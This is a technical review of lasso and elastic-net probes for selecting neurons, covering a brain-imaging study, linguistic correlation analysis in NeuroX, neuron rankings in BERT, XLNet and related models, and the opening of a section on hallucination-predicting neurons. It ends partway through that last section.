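The most detailed comparison of this kind comes from brain imaging. *Prediction and interpretation of distributed neural activity with sparse models* (Carroll, Cecchi and colleagues, 2008) used scans of three people playing a virtual-reality game. Each scan divides the brain into 33,000 to 35,000 small volumes called voxels, which are analogous to a language model's neurons here. The researchers predicted 24 variables over time, such as whether the person was hearing instructions or picking up an object. Each person had two usable sessions of 704 time points, so the researchers could train a model on one session, test it on the other, and compare the voxels selected when training on each.

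The lasso and the elastic net predicted about equally well. Raising λ2 from 0.1 to 2.0 also made little difference to prediction, but it usually increased the overlap between the voxels selected in the two sessions and slightly increased their number. The models kept 296 voxels on average when λ2 was 2.0. The study's λ2 is on the same scale as the one used here.

This is fair evidence that grouping makes selections more repeatable with almost no loss of accuracy, but the overlap comparison used only a weak and a strong L2 term, not a pure lasso. The overlap was also low even with the strong term. Averaged across the three people, the two sessions shared at most 17% of all the voxels that either one selected, for any of the 24 variables. Two random sets of 296 voxels would share less than 1%, so the selections weren't arbitrary, but most of the voxels still changed from one session to the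 next. Carroll and colleagues also chose the number of voxels by performance on the test session, which inflates the accuracy figures, although they got nearly the same results when they split that session in two.

In the maps for one person and one variable, the spoken instructions, the model with λ2 = 2.0 had large clusters, most prominently in language areas. The model with λ2 = 0.1 had seven main clusters, three of which didn't overlap with any cluster in the other map. Strengthening the L2 term had therefore removed some regions as well as filling in the neighbours of voxels already selected. One of the removed regions was an area that researchers usually associate with working memory, yet the two models predicted almost equally well.

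There is much less evidence for language models. Fan and colleagues' benchmark of ranking methods found that the top neurons from lasso and elastic-net probes on BERT overlapped by at most 64%, with λ1 = 0.01 for both and λ2 = 0.01 for the elastic net. Even a modest L2 term can therefore change a good part of the list, but the overlap doesn't show which list would work better on new text. A search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no study that selects neurons with both lasso and elastic net on the same language-model activations and compares both how well the lists predict and how often they recur.

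Recent work has adopted the elastic net without that comparison. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons that predict errors in the references a language model writes. They used 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and measured how much each contributes to its layer's output. They chose an elastic net with an L1 share of 0.8 because, they write, these values are highly correlated across neighbouring neurons. (The order of units within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so correlated neurons needn't be next to each other.)

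With that share, λ2 is a quarter of λ1. If λ1 were 0.03 on standardized inputs, λ2 would be 0.0075, and by the rule of thumb for logistic probes, the penalty would strongly group only neurons correlated at about 0.97 or more. Chen and colleagues also chose the total strength with a score that rewards short lists of neurons, which discourages selecting whole groups.

The L2 term could still matter in the next step, where Chen and colleagues refitted the probe on 20 random subsamples, each with half the data, and kept only neurons that it selected in more than 60% of them. Suppose two near-duplicate neurons are equally good predictors and a lasso selects one or the other at random. Each would be selected in about half of the subsamples, so both would usually miss the cutoff, even though the lasso selected one of them every time. An elastic net with an L2 term strong enough to select both every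 time would keep the pair. Running the same procedure with an L1 share of 1 would show how many neurons were kept only because of the L2 term, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a run.

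## How does linguistic correlation analysis rank neurons?

Linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) trains a single elastic-net probe on a whole set of labels, such as all the parts of speech, and uses the probe's weights to rank neurons. Dalvi and colleagues introduced it in 2019. They chose the elastic net because they expected some properties to depend on single specialized neurons and others on groups of neurons.

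### The models and the labels

The study used translation models and language models built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that were standard before transformers. The translation models translated English to French, French to English and German to English. Dalvi and colleagues trained the English–French models on 2 million sentences from United Nations documents. They trained the language models on the source side of the translation data.

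A neuron here is one coordinate of an LSTM's output. The translation encoder, which processes the source sentence, has two layers. Each layer runs in both directions, with 500 coordinates per direction, giving 2 × 2 × 500 = 2,000 neurons per word. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), a related paper from the same group, joins layers and directions in the same way. The language models run only from left to right, so with the same layer sizes they would have 1,000 neurons.

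The main label sets were parts of speech, morphological tags (which also record details such as person, number and tense) and semantic tags such as "location" or "month of year". Automatic taggers supplied the first two. The semantic tags came from an existing annotated collection of English text, with 42,000 sentences for training and 12,000 for testing.

### One probe for all the labels

The probe has a separate list of weights θ_l for each label l. Its probability for a label, given a word's activations z, is

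P(l) = exp(θ_l·z) / Σ exp(θ_m·z)

where the sum runs over all the labels m. Training minimizes

−Σ log P(correct label) + a‖θ‖₁ + b‖θ‖₂²

over all the words in the training sentences, where a and b are the penalty strengths.

Adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every label changes no prediction, so the prediction loss depends only on the differences between those weights. The penalties set the overall level of the weights. The L1 penalty alone would make their median zero, and the L2 penalty alone would make their average zero. A neuron's weight for "noun" therefore measures how the neuron separates nouns from the other labels in the set, and it can change if the analyst splits or merges some of those labels.

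### From weights to a ranking

The ranking algorithm works as follows:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by absolute weight.
2. Take neurons from the top until they make up p% of the label's weight mass, the sum of all its absolute weights.
3. Merge the lists for all the labels.
4. Add any new neurons to the end of the ranking.
5. Raise p and repeat, up to 100%.

Suppose a part-of-speech probe reads four neurons and has these weights for two of its labels:

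| Neuron | Noun | Determiner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| B | −0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weight mass | 2.00 | 0.50 |

For nouns, neuron A has 40% of the weight mass, A and B together have 70%, and the first three have 90%. For determiners, neuron D alone has 80%. Raising p in steps of 25 points and merging just these two labels gives:

| p | Noun | Determiner | New in the ranking |
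|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | D | A, D |
| 50% | A, B | D | B |
| 75% | A, B, C | D | C |
| 100% | all | all | none |

The final ranking is A and D, then B, then C. D's largest weight is 0.40 and B's is 0.60, but D ranks higher because the algorithm compares each weight only with the other weights for the same label. This prevents labels with large weights from filling the top of the ranking. A neuron therefore ranks near the bottom only if its share of the weight is small for every label.

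The algorithm doesn't order neurons that enter at the same step, such as A and D, and the NeuroX documentation describes the order within a step as arbitrary. This affects short lists most. The toolkit starts with the top neuron for every label, so with 45 labels, roughly the size of the standard English tag set, the first step can add up to 45 neurons. A "top 10" from the merged ranking could then be any ten of them.

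The number of neurons k depends on where the analyst cuts the list, not on how many weights are zero. In the example, a cut at 25% of the weight mass selects one neuron for each label, while a cut at 75% selects three for nouns and one for determiners. Dalvi and colleagues used the 25% cut to count neurons for individual labels. To test the merged ranking, they kept its top 10, 15 or 20%.

### How NeuroX trains the probe

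The training code in NeuroX differs from the published formula in two ways. The formula sums the loss over all words, but the code averages it over each batch of 32 words before adding the penalties, so the L1 strength a equals λ1 rather than λ1 divided by the number of words. The code also uses the square root of the sum of squared weights as its L2 penalty, while the formula uses the sum itself.

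A comment in the code states that the square root makes no difference, because the penalty strength can compensate. This is true in that every solution with one version is also a solution with the other at some strength, but the same strength has a different effect in each version. With the square root, b has the effect of a λ2 equal to b divided by the size of the whole weight matrix. If that size is 10, a b of 0.00001 acts like a λ2 of 0.000001.

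The current toolkit may not match the code behind the 2019 results. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023) describe it in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* as a redesign of a version that supported only one translation library. Still, the 2019 results are consistent with a loss that was averaged rather than summed. With an L1 strength of 0.1, accuracy on English parts of speech fell to 14.30%, the same as at every stronger setting, which is presumably what the probe gets by always guessing the most common tag. A penalty of that strength would have had almost no effect if the loss had been summed over all the words in 20,000 sentences.

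Because NeuroX trains with Adam and has no soft-thresholding step, its weights hover near zero instead of reaching it. *GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) shows that with plain gradient steps, a stronger penalty can make these weights larger. In the simplest case, the objective is only an L1 penalty, so every weight should be zero. With a step size of 0.01 and λ1 = 1, a weight that starts at 0.5053 ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With λ1 = 100, it alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947.

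Adam, by contrast, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the leftover movement around zero depends mainly on the learning rate. Kumar shows that for RMSProp, a closely related optimizer, λ1 has no effect in this simplest case.

These leftover weights matter even though no one counts them as selected, because they add to the weight mass. Suppose ten neurons each have a weight of 0.5 for some label, and the other 1,990 have leftover weights. The table shows how many neurons make up 25% of the weight mass:

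| Size of the leftover weights | Weight mass | Neurons in the 25% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 7.0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 24.9 | 133 |

The ten informative neurons are the same in every row, so a label can seem to involve many neurons because training left many small weights. NeuroX also has a function that keeps neurons whose weight exceeds a chosen fraction of the label's largest weight. With a fraction of one half, it would select the same ten neurons in all three rows.

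### Choosing the penalties by accuracy

Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values for each penalty on English part-of-speech tagging. These are some of the accuracies:

| λ1 | b = 0 | b = 0.00001 | b = 0.001 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% | 93.71% | 80.51% |
| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 93.40% | 93.09% | 80.31% |
| 0.0001 | 90.87% | 90.87% | 90.66% | 78.81% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 82.80% | 82.71% | 67.00% |
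| 0.01 | 47.73% | 47.73% | 47.68% | 23.51% |

Linguistic correlation analysis sets the strengths of both the L1 and L2 penalties to 0.00001 for every language and label set. This value was chosen to balance selecting single neurons with selecting groups, while keeping accuracy close to that of a probe without penalties. It lowers accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

No setting in the grid beat the probe without penalties, so accuracy gives no reason to use a penalty at all. The reason for using one is its effect on the ranking, which the grid doesn't measure. Showing how much the top neurons change from one setting to the next would have been more useful for this choice. (The group's later work used an explicit rule to choose the penalties.)

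The chosen L1 penalty is also very weak. For a label that applies to 1% of words, a neuron can enter an empty probe if its class averages differ by about 0.001 standard deviations. Chance alone would usually produce a larger difference in a dataset of this size, so even an exact solver would probably give most neurons a non-zero weight.

At this λ1, the L2 term changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, or one word in 10,000. This is weak evidence that the term is useless, because accuracy is a poor guide to the L2 strength. But the chosen strength is too small to group neurons much. Even with the squared penalty from the paper, λ2 would be 0.00002. By the rule of thumb for logistic probes, this strongly groups only neurons correlated at about 0.9999 or more. The threshold is somewhat lower for rare labels and for neurons whose activations vary little.

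Near-duplicate neurons may still get similar weights, because Adam updates them in nearly the same way. If so, the optimizer produces the grouping that Dalvi and colleagues wanted from the elastic net.

NeuroX's training function doesn't standardize the activations, so differences in scale between neurons can distort the ranking. This is less of a problem for LSTMs, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, than for transformers, whose activations have no fixed bounds.

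### Testing the ranking, with and without retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested the merged ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained probe and set all activations to zero except those of the top 10% of neurons, then repeated this with only the bottom 10% kept. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on each group of neurons alone. The baseline in the table gives each word its most frequent tag, and unknown words the most common tag overall.

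| Model and labels | Baseline | All neurons | Masked: top / bottom 10% | Retrained: top / bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 63.2 / 23.8% | 88.4 / 72.1% |
| Translation, English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 69.8 / 15.8% | 89.1 / 80.6% |
| Translation, English semantic | 84.2% | 90.1% | 51.5 / 16.3% | 85.6 / 73.4% |
| Translation, German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 65.9 / 15.7% | 91.4 / 77.1% |
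| Language model, French part of speech | 92.8% | 92.4% | 41.6 / 23.8% | 83.7 / 61.8% |
| Language model, English part of speech | 91.6% | 92.9% | 54.2 / 18.4% | 85.8 / 62.4% |
| Language model, English semantic | 84.2% | 86.0% | 49.7 / 21.9% | 78.9 / 67.8% |
| Language model, German part of speech | 89.3% | 92.3% | 39.7 / 16.7% | 87.2 / 41.7% |

For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe's accuracy is 69.8% when masking leaves only the top neurons and 15.8% when it leaves only the bottom ones, barely above the 14.3% from always guessing the same tag. Dalvi and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the ranking is correct, but a large gap is almost inevitable because the test reuses the weights that produced the ranking. The top neurons therefore contribute most to the probe's output, and the bottom ones contribute very little. Setting activations to zero also shifts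 the output whenever a neuron's average isn't zero, so part of the lost accuracy may not come from lost information.

Retraining gives a more useful comparison because the new probe learns its own weights. The top 200 neurons then reach 89.1% and the bottom 200 reach 80.6%. The gap shrinks from 54 percentage points to 8.5, mostly because the bottom neurons gain almost 65 points. They already contained a lot of information about parts of speech, but the first probe relied little on it because other neurons supplied the same information. With the top and bottom 20% of neurons, the figures are 91.2% and 87.2%.

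The top neurons predict part of speech better than the bottom ones, but many other neurons predict it too. A random set of 200 neurons would probably score somewhere between the two, so comparing the top neurons with the bottom ones makes the method look better than a comparison with random neurons would. The study doesn't report results for a random set.

Dropout may have contributed to this redundancy. The translation models in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* had a dropout rate of 0.3.

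#### Translation models and language models

After retraining, the top 10% of neurons outperformed the bottom 10% by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information over more neurons, though they add that the difference in architecture could explain the result.

The number of neurons is a simpler explanation. If the language models have 1,000 neurons, their top 10% is 100 neurons, compared with 200 in the translation models, and smaller sets tend to show larger gaps. The language models' top and bottom 20% would contain 200 neurons each, and the average gap between those is 9.9 points, which is smaller than the translation models' gap for the same number of neurons.

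### Narrow margins over the baseline

The probes trained on all neurons often beat the baseline by only a point or two. For English parts of speech, the margins are 1.9 points for the translation model and 1.3 for the language model. The probe does worse than the baseline in two of the twelve combinations of model and label set: French parts of speech in the language model (92.4% against 92.8%) and French morphology in the translation model (88.0% against 89.5%). The paper's text mentions only the first.

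A narrow margin over the baseline makes it hard to tell what the highly ranked neurons represent. The baseline uses only the word's identity, which an encoder's activations also largely reveal. A probe could therefore come close to the baseline's accuracy by recognizing common words and learning their usual tags, even if no neuron represented "noun" or "verb" in general. The bottom neurons' 80.6% accuracy may likewise come from many neurons that each help to identify words.

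The best evidence that the probe uses more than word identity comes from semantic tagging in the translation model, where it beats the baseline by 5.9 points. Even when retrained on only the top 10% of neurons, it beats the baseline by 1.4 points. Testing the probe on words that can take several tags, or on words missing from its training data, would show more directly whether the probe relies on word identity.

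### Focused and distributed properties

Dalvi and colleagues also counted the neurons that make up 25% of the weight mass for each of several labels in the translation models. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each had several dozen. Full stops, English adverbs such as "where" and "when", and German postpositions had fewer than ten, and the semantic tag for months had a couple. They conclude that the network represents open word classes, which can gain new members, across many neurons and closed classes in a few.

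Nine of the ten words that most strongly activate neuron 1925 in the English–French model are names of months (the other is "presidential"). Neuron 1960 responds to negations such as "no", "not" and "neither", and neuron 1590 responds to numbers.

The contrast probably describes the probe's weights accurately, but it may reflect vocabulary more than grammar. There are only twelve months, so one neuron that responds to those words is enough to predict the label. Nouns include thousands of unrelated words, so a probe has to combine many neurons to cover them. Dalvi and colleagues didn't retrain probes on the few neurons found for each label, so the counts don't show that those neurons are sufficient.

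Label frequency could also affect the counts, because the same λ1 is effectively stronger for a rare label and pushes more of its small weights toward zero. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, since full stops are common and still had few neurons.

Some neurons serve several labels. Neuron 1902 has a high positive activation for third-person present-tense verbs, such as "supports", and a strongly negative one for past-tense verbs. The ranking uses absolute weights because a neuron like this is useful for both labels, with weights of opposite sign. The researchers also found neurons that all the adjective labels shared, and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. For the French future tense, several neurons for particular verb forms in the morphology probe corresponded to a single neuron in the part-of-speech probe. They interpret this as a hierarchy of linguistic properties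 inside the model. These examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't compare the amount of sharing with what chance would produce.

### Does translation depend on the ranked neurons?

To test whether the translation model uses the ranked neurons, Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero in the model itself, in ranked order, and measured translation quality with BLEU. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

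LCA was compared with a second ranking that needs no labels. For each language pair, this ranking uses three models trained on different data and scores each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models. Neurons that recur across models are probably important for translation. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

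In the English–French model, removing neurons in LCA order lowered BLEU more than starting from the bottom of the cross-model ranking, but less than starting from the top. Using the semantic ranking lowered it slightly more than using the part-of-speech ranking. The highly ranked neurons therefore affect translation, but the bottom of the cross-model ranking is a weak baseline because it contains the neurons that matter least. Without a comparison to random order, we can't tell whether the LCA neurons matter more than average. BLEU measures overall translation quality, so a lower score doesn't show that the model lost its ability to handle parts of speech in particular.

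Dalvi and colleagues say in a poster that linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) may miss neurons that are important to the model. Their 2023 toolkit paper notes that most neuron-ranking methods rely on correlations, which may not reflect the knowledge a model uses in its predictions.

Changing a neuron and checking for a specific effect is a more direct test. In *NeuroX*, Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018) suggested using a labelled task to find the neurons for gender, then setting their values to get the desired gender in a translation. The poster reports experiments of this kind, in which the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with a chosen value after the model had read the source sentence. They could change the tense of the translation in up to 67% of cases, so the network clearly uses some of the neurons that track tense. They could change number in only 37% of cases and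 gender in 21%.

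## What did elastic-net probes find in pretrained transformers?

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) to four pretrained models from 2018 and 2019. Neurons are again coordinates of layer outputs, including the embedding layer's, so BERT and XLNet have 9,984 each. ELMo, a recurrent model, has 3,072, and T-ELMo, its transformer version, has 7,168. All four models are small by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

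The researchers kept the 2019 ranking algorithm. They added a formula for choosing the penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues had chosen by hand, and a procedure for finding how many of the ranked neurons are enough to predict the labels.

### A score for choosing the penalties

For each pair of penalty strengths, the researchers train a probe and rank the neurons. They then measure the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons and with only the bottom 20%, setting all other activations to zero. The score is

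S(λ1, λ2) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l)

Here A_t and A_b are the accuracies with the top and bottom neurons. A_z is the accuracy of a probe on all the neurons without penalties, and A_l is its accuracy with the current penalties. Both α and β are 0.5. The first part raises the score if the probe relies heavily on its top neurons and very little on its bottom ones. The second part lowers the score if the penalties reduce accuracy.

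The first row below uses the published accuracies for part of speech in BERT, except for the probe without penalties, where 96.3% is assumed. The second row shows a made-up probe with a stronger penalty.

| Probe | A_t | A_b | A_l | A_z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 90.2 | 16.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 36.5 |
| Stronger penalty | 90.0 | 10.0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 37.5 |

The second probe scores higher, despite being almost 5 points less accurate, because its gap between top and bottom neurons is 6.7 points wider. The score therefore favors penalties that concentrate the probe's weight. The 2020 study also presents this gap as evidence that the rankings are correct, but the search had selected the penalties partly to widen it.

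*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), the journal version of this work, describes the same masking, but its pseudocode trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons instead. Retraining would change which penalties score best, because it nearly closes the gap between the top and bottom neurons. In the same paper, retrained probes on the top and bottom 5% of BERT's neurons differ by only 2.7 points, so the first part of the score would be about 1.4 instead of 37, and accuracy would matter much more.

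### The smallest sufficient set

To find how many neurons are enough, the researchers retrain a probe on only the top 1% of ranked neurons. They keep adding the next 1% and retraining until the accuracy is within a threshold of the accuracy with all neurons. In BERT, each step adds about 100 neurons.

They did this for four tasks that label words: part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking and CCG supertagging. Chunking marks where phrases such as noun phrases begin and continue, and CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with its neighbours. The table shows the size of the smallest set with a threshold of 0.5 percentage points, then 2.

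| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |

With the tighter threshold, a probe using 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons tags parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all of them. For CCG supertagging, 1,500 neurons give 92.36% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.16% from all 9,984. The researchers conclude that word-level properties need fewer neurons than syntax.

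The set sizes depend heavily on the threshold. Loosening it from 0.5 to 2 points shrinks most sets by between a third and two-thirds, and T-ELMo's CCG set by 70%. The figures are also rough. XLNet's semantic set has 400 neurons at both thresholds but accuracies of 92.62% and 90.92%, so one entry may be a mistake. In the journal version, Durrani and colleagues loosened the threshold from 0.5 to 1 point, yet BERT's part-of-speech set grew from 4% of the neurons to 5%.

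### Would other neurons have been enough?

A probe can do well on a small set of neurons even if other neurons also encode the property, or if the ranking wasn't needed to find such a set. To test this, Durrani and colleagues retrained probes on bottom-ranked and random sets of the same size. The table gives some of the accuracies, including one for a multilingual version of BERT. The sets contain 5% of the neurons, or 10% for chunking.

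| Model and task | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 96.16% | 95.92% | 94.12% | 93.20% |
| XLNet, part of speech | 96.19% | 96.49% | 95.19% | 91.20% |
| BERT, semantic tags | 92.11% | 92.18% | 90.01% | 90.00% |
| BERT, chunking | 95.09% | 94.99% | 92.57% | 91.60% |
| Multilingual BERT, English part of speech | 94.48% | 94.60% | 94.55% | 94.48% |

The ranking helps: the top neurons beat random ones by 1.3 to 3.0 points on the three main tasks in BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. For part of speech in BERT, the random set makes 44% more errors than the top set. But with a threshold of 2.5 points, a random 5% of neurons would have been a sufficient set for part of speech and semantic tags in all three models. In multilingual BERT, even the bottom 5% does as well as all the neurons.

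The result is less surprising given that 5% is 499 neurons, about two-thirds of a BERT layer, and that most single layers are enough for part of speech. Almost any few hundred neurons are enough, and the top-ranked ones do slightly better, so it is misleading to say that this property needs few neurons. Durrani and colleagues similarly conclude that many subsets with the same information coexist in the network.

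As in the 2019 study, masking gave very different results. Keeping a random 20% of BERT's neurons and masking the rest, without retraining, gave a part-of-speech accuracy of only 28.45%.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, selected neurons had a larger advantage over random ones in smaller sets, so sets of several hundred are a weak test of the ranking. Running the smallest-set search on randomly ordered neurons as well would be useful. If BERT needed 1,000 random neurons to match 400 ranked ones, the ratio would measure how much the ranking helps and would depend less on the threshold than either number alone.

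### Why syntax seemed to need more neurons

CCG supertagging has by far the most labels. Because the ranking starts with the top neuron for every label, its first step could add over 1,000 neurons, so the 1,500 neurons selected for BERT may partly reflect the size of the label set. About 700 neurons were enough with the looser threshold, so the number of labels doesn't set a strict minimum. Many labels must share neurons or be too rare to affect accuracy much.

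Chunking has the fewest labels but needed more than twice as many neurons as part of speech in BERT, so the number of labels can't explain its result. The penalties might explain some of the difference. For BERT and XLNet, the search chose an L1 strength of 0.001 for part of speech but 0.0001 for chunking, and a weaker penalty leaves the weights spread over more neurons. But in T-ELMo, the search chose the same penalties for both tasks, and chunking still needed 860 neurons, twice the 430 needed for part of speech. Chunking also had fewer training sentences (8,881, compared with 36,557 for part of speech), which makes it harder to rank neurons reliably.

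Chunking and part-of-speech tagging probably do differ too. A word's chunk label depends on its neighbours more than its part of speech does, so recognizing common words helps a probe less with chunking. But the experiments don't separate this from the effects of the training data.

The threshold also allows a different relative increase in errors for each task. BERT's full probe mislabels 4.0% of words for part of speech and 7.8% for CCG, so a loss of 0.5 points allows 13% more errors for part of speech but only 6% more for CCG.

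In every model, the probes needed fewer neurons for interjections and the tag for "to" than for plural proper nouns. As in the 2019 study, this difference may reflect vocabulary more than grammar, since the tag for "to" covers a single word and proper nouns include thousands of names.

A single neuron's top words can fit more than one explanation. Durrani and colleagues list an XLNet neuron for third-person singular verbs. Its top words are "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses" and "refunds". "Installments" is a noun, and several of the others can be nouns, so the neuron may respond to the final "-s" instead of the verb form.

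### Testing for memorized words

The researchers ran control tasks to check whether their probes had merely memorized words. A control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

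The 2020 study ran a control version of all four tasks. For part of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 points with all neurons to 31.68 with the top 400. Accuracy on the real labels hardly changed, so almost all the increase came from the drop in control-task accuracy, from about 82% to 64%.

The researchers interpret the higher selectivity as a sign that their selection works. But a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights for memorizing words than one with 9,984, so a probe on 400 random neurons would probably have higher selectivity too. Neither this study nor the journal version reports selectivity for random sets. The 64% is high for arbitrary labels, so the probe can still identify many words from the selected neurons.

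### Layers and activation scale

The probes took all the layers as input together, so the researchers could count the selected neurons from each layer. Most of the neurons selected for part of speech came from the lower layers in XLNet and T-ELMo, but BERT's came from every layer. The neurons selected for CCG were mostly in the final layers, though BERT's were again more spread out. The journal version adds a task in which the probe predicts a word's suffix, and most of the neurons selected for it were in the first two layers.

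The probes found word forms in lower layers and syntax in higher ones, which agrees with earlier work that trained a separate probe on each layer. The 2020 study argues that a joint probe, trained on all layers together, shows more clearly where the information is. Separate probes had found that layer 1 of T-ELMo was best for part of speech but that layers 2 and 3 were almost as good, whereas the joint probe selected mostly from layer 1. But an L1 penalty tends to drop near-duplicate features, so the joint probe's selections would be concentrated like this even if the layers were nearly equal. The separate probes are therefore better evidence of what each layer contains.

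The researchers also reported that XLNet's embedding layer contributed no neurons for part of speech, but this finding depends on the scale of the activations. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, reran the part-of-speech analysis on BERT and XLNet with raw and with standardized activations. With standardized activations, XLNet's embedding layer contributed the most neurons instead of none, and layer 1, which had dominated, contributed relatively few. BERT's last layer went from contributing the fewest neurons to being among the top contributors.

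Low variance can produce this effect, because penalties put low-variance neurons at a disadvantage when a probe is trained on raw activations. Scale also matters for other classifiers. Sajjad and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers on XLNet's activations to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Standardizing the activations raised accuracy from 69.6% to 80.7% for the embedding layer and from 66.6% to 82.2% for the last layer. The original activations already contained the information that the classifiers needed, but their scale made it hard to use.

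Activation scale could also explain some of the reported differences between models. The 2020 study found that XLNet had fewer neurons per label than the other models, although its part-of-speech set was as large as BERT's. The researchers concluded that XLNet's neurons specialize in particular labels, while BERT's serve several. The search chose the same penalty strengths for both models on this task, but the effective penalty still differs if their activations have different scales. Sajjad and colleagues report only how the selected neurons are distributed across layers, so we don't know whether the contrast between specialized and shared neurons remains after standardizing the activations. The journal version, which has three authors in common with their paper, still reports the XLNet embedding result and doesn't mention standardization.

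### After fine-tuning

*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* examines BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet before and after fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a specific task. The researchers used six tasks from GLUE, a collection of sentence-level benchmarks, and ranked neurons separately in the original and fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, more of the selected neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet came from lower layers. In BERT, their distribution across layers changed much less.

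The study's separate probes for each layer suggest that a probe on the whole network would select more neurons from the lower layers because the upper ones had become less useful. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the upper layers lost information about parts of speech and phrases, with accuracy falling by more than 35 points in RoBERTa and 70 in XLNet. Accuracy in the lower layers also fell, but only slightly. BERT kept its accuracy up to layer 9 on most of the tasks, so there was less reason for the probe to select different neurons. The researchers describe the shift as linguistic neurons relocating to lower layers, but nothing in the experiment shows neurons taking on new roles.

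Fine-tuning also seemed to make the information less redundant. These are the part-of-speech accuracies from the journal version, for retrained probes on the top and bottom 5% of neurons:

| Fine-tuned on | BERT: top / bottom | RoBERTa: top / bottom | XLNet: top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.9 / 93.2% | 96.5 / 93.2% | 96.5 / 91.2% |
| paraphrases (MRPC) | 95.9 / 93.1% | 95.2 / 91.1% | 95.2 / 78.8% |
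| sentiment (SST-2) | 95.9 / 93.4% | 95.7 / 60.4% | 95.0 / 35.2% |
| questions and answers (QNLI) | 96.1 / 93.5% | 95.8 / 84.3% | 94.7 / 10.4% |

Probes retrained on the top neurons stay accurate in every model, but those retrained on the bottom neurons do much worse in RoBERTa and XLNet. This fits the loss of information in the upper layers, though the lowest accuracies look suspicious. Always guessing the most common tag gave about 14% accuracy on the English data of the 2019 study and would probably give a similar result here. A retrained probe should do at least that well, so 10.4% suggests that training failed, possibly because of the activations' scale.

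The chunking results also raise doubts because they differ between the 2021 study and its journal version. For XLNet fine-tuned on QNLI, the 2021 study reports 33.3% accuracy with the bottom 10% of neurons, while the journal version reports 79.4%. For XLNet fine-tuned on sentiment, the figures are 39.7% and 80.3%. The journal version doesn't explain these differences. The bottom neurons do worse after fine-tuning in both versions, but the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

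The 2021 study also removed whole layers to test whether the tasks depend on linguistic information. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers and to 61.6% without its bottom six above the embeddings. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% and 78.4%, respectively. The researchers think RoBERTa lost more without its bottom layers because its linguistic information is there. But removing those layers also removes everything else they compute and gives the layers above unfamiliar inputs, so the result is little evidence about the selected neurons. In the journal version, Durrani and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information their probes find.

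## Did L1 probes find hallucination neurons?

More recent work has used L1 probes to look for neurons (units inside feed-forward blocks) that predict hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to detect hallucinated answers, and that scaling these neurons up makes the model more compliant. Follow-up studies in 2026 support the detection claim, at least for factual questions. But they also found that quite different sets of neurons can detect hallucinations, and they give little reason to think that the selected neurons cause hallucinations.

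### From sampled answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model under study to each of a set of questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without refusing. This filter removes answers that were wrong only because of random sampling. GPT-4o then marked the answer tokens in each response, so that in "The capital is Paris" only "Paris" counts.

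For every neuron, they measured how much it contributes to the output of its feed-forward block at each token. The measure is called CETT:

contribution of neuron j = |z_j|·‖v_j‖ / ‖h‖

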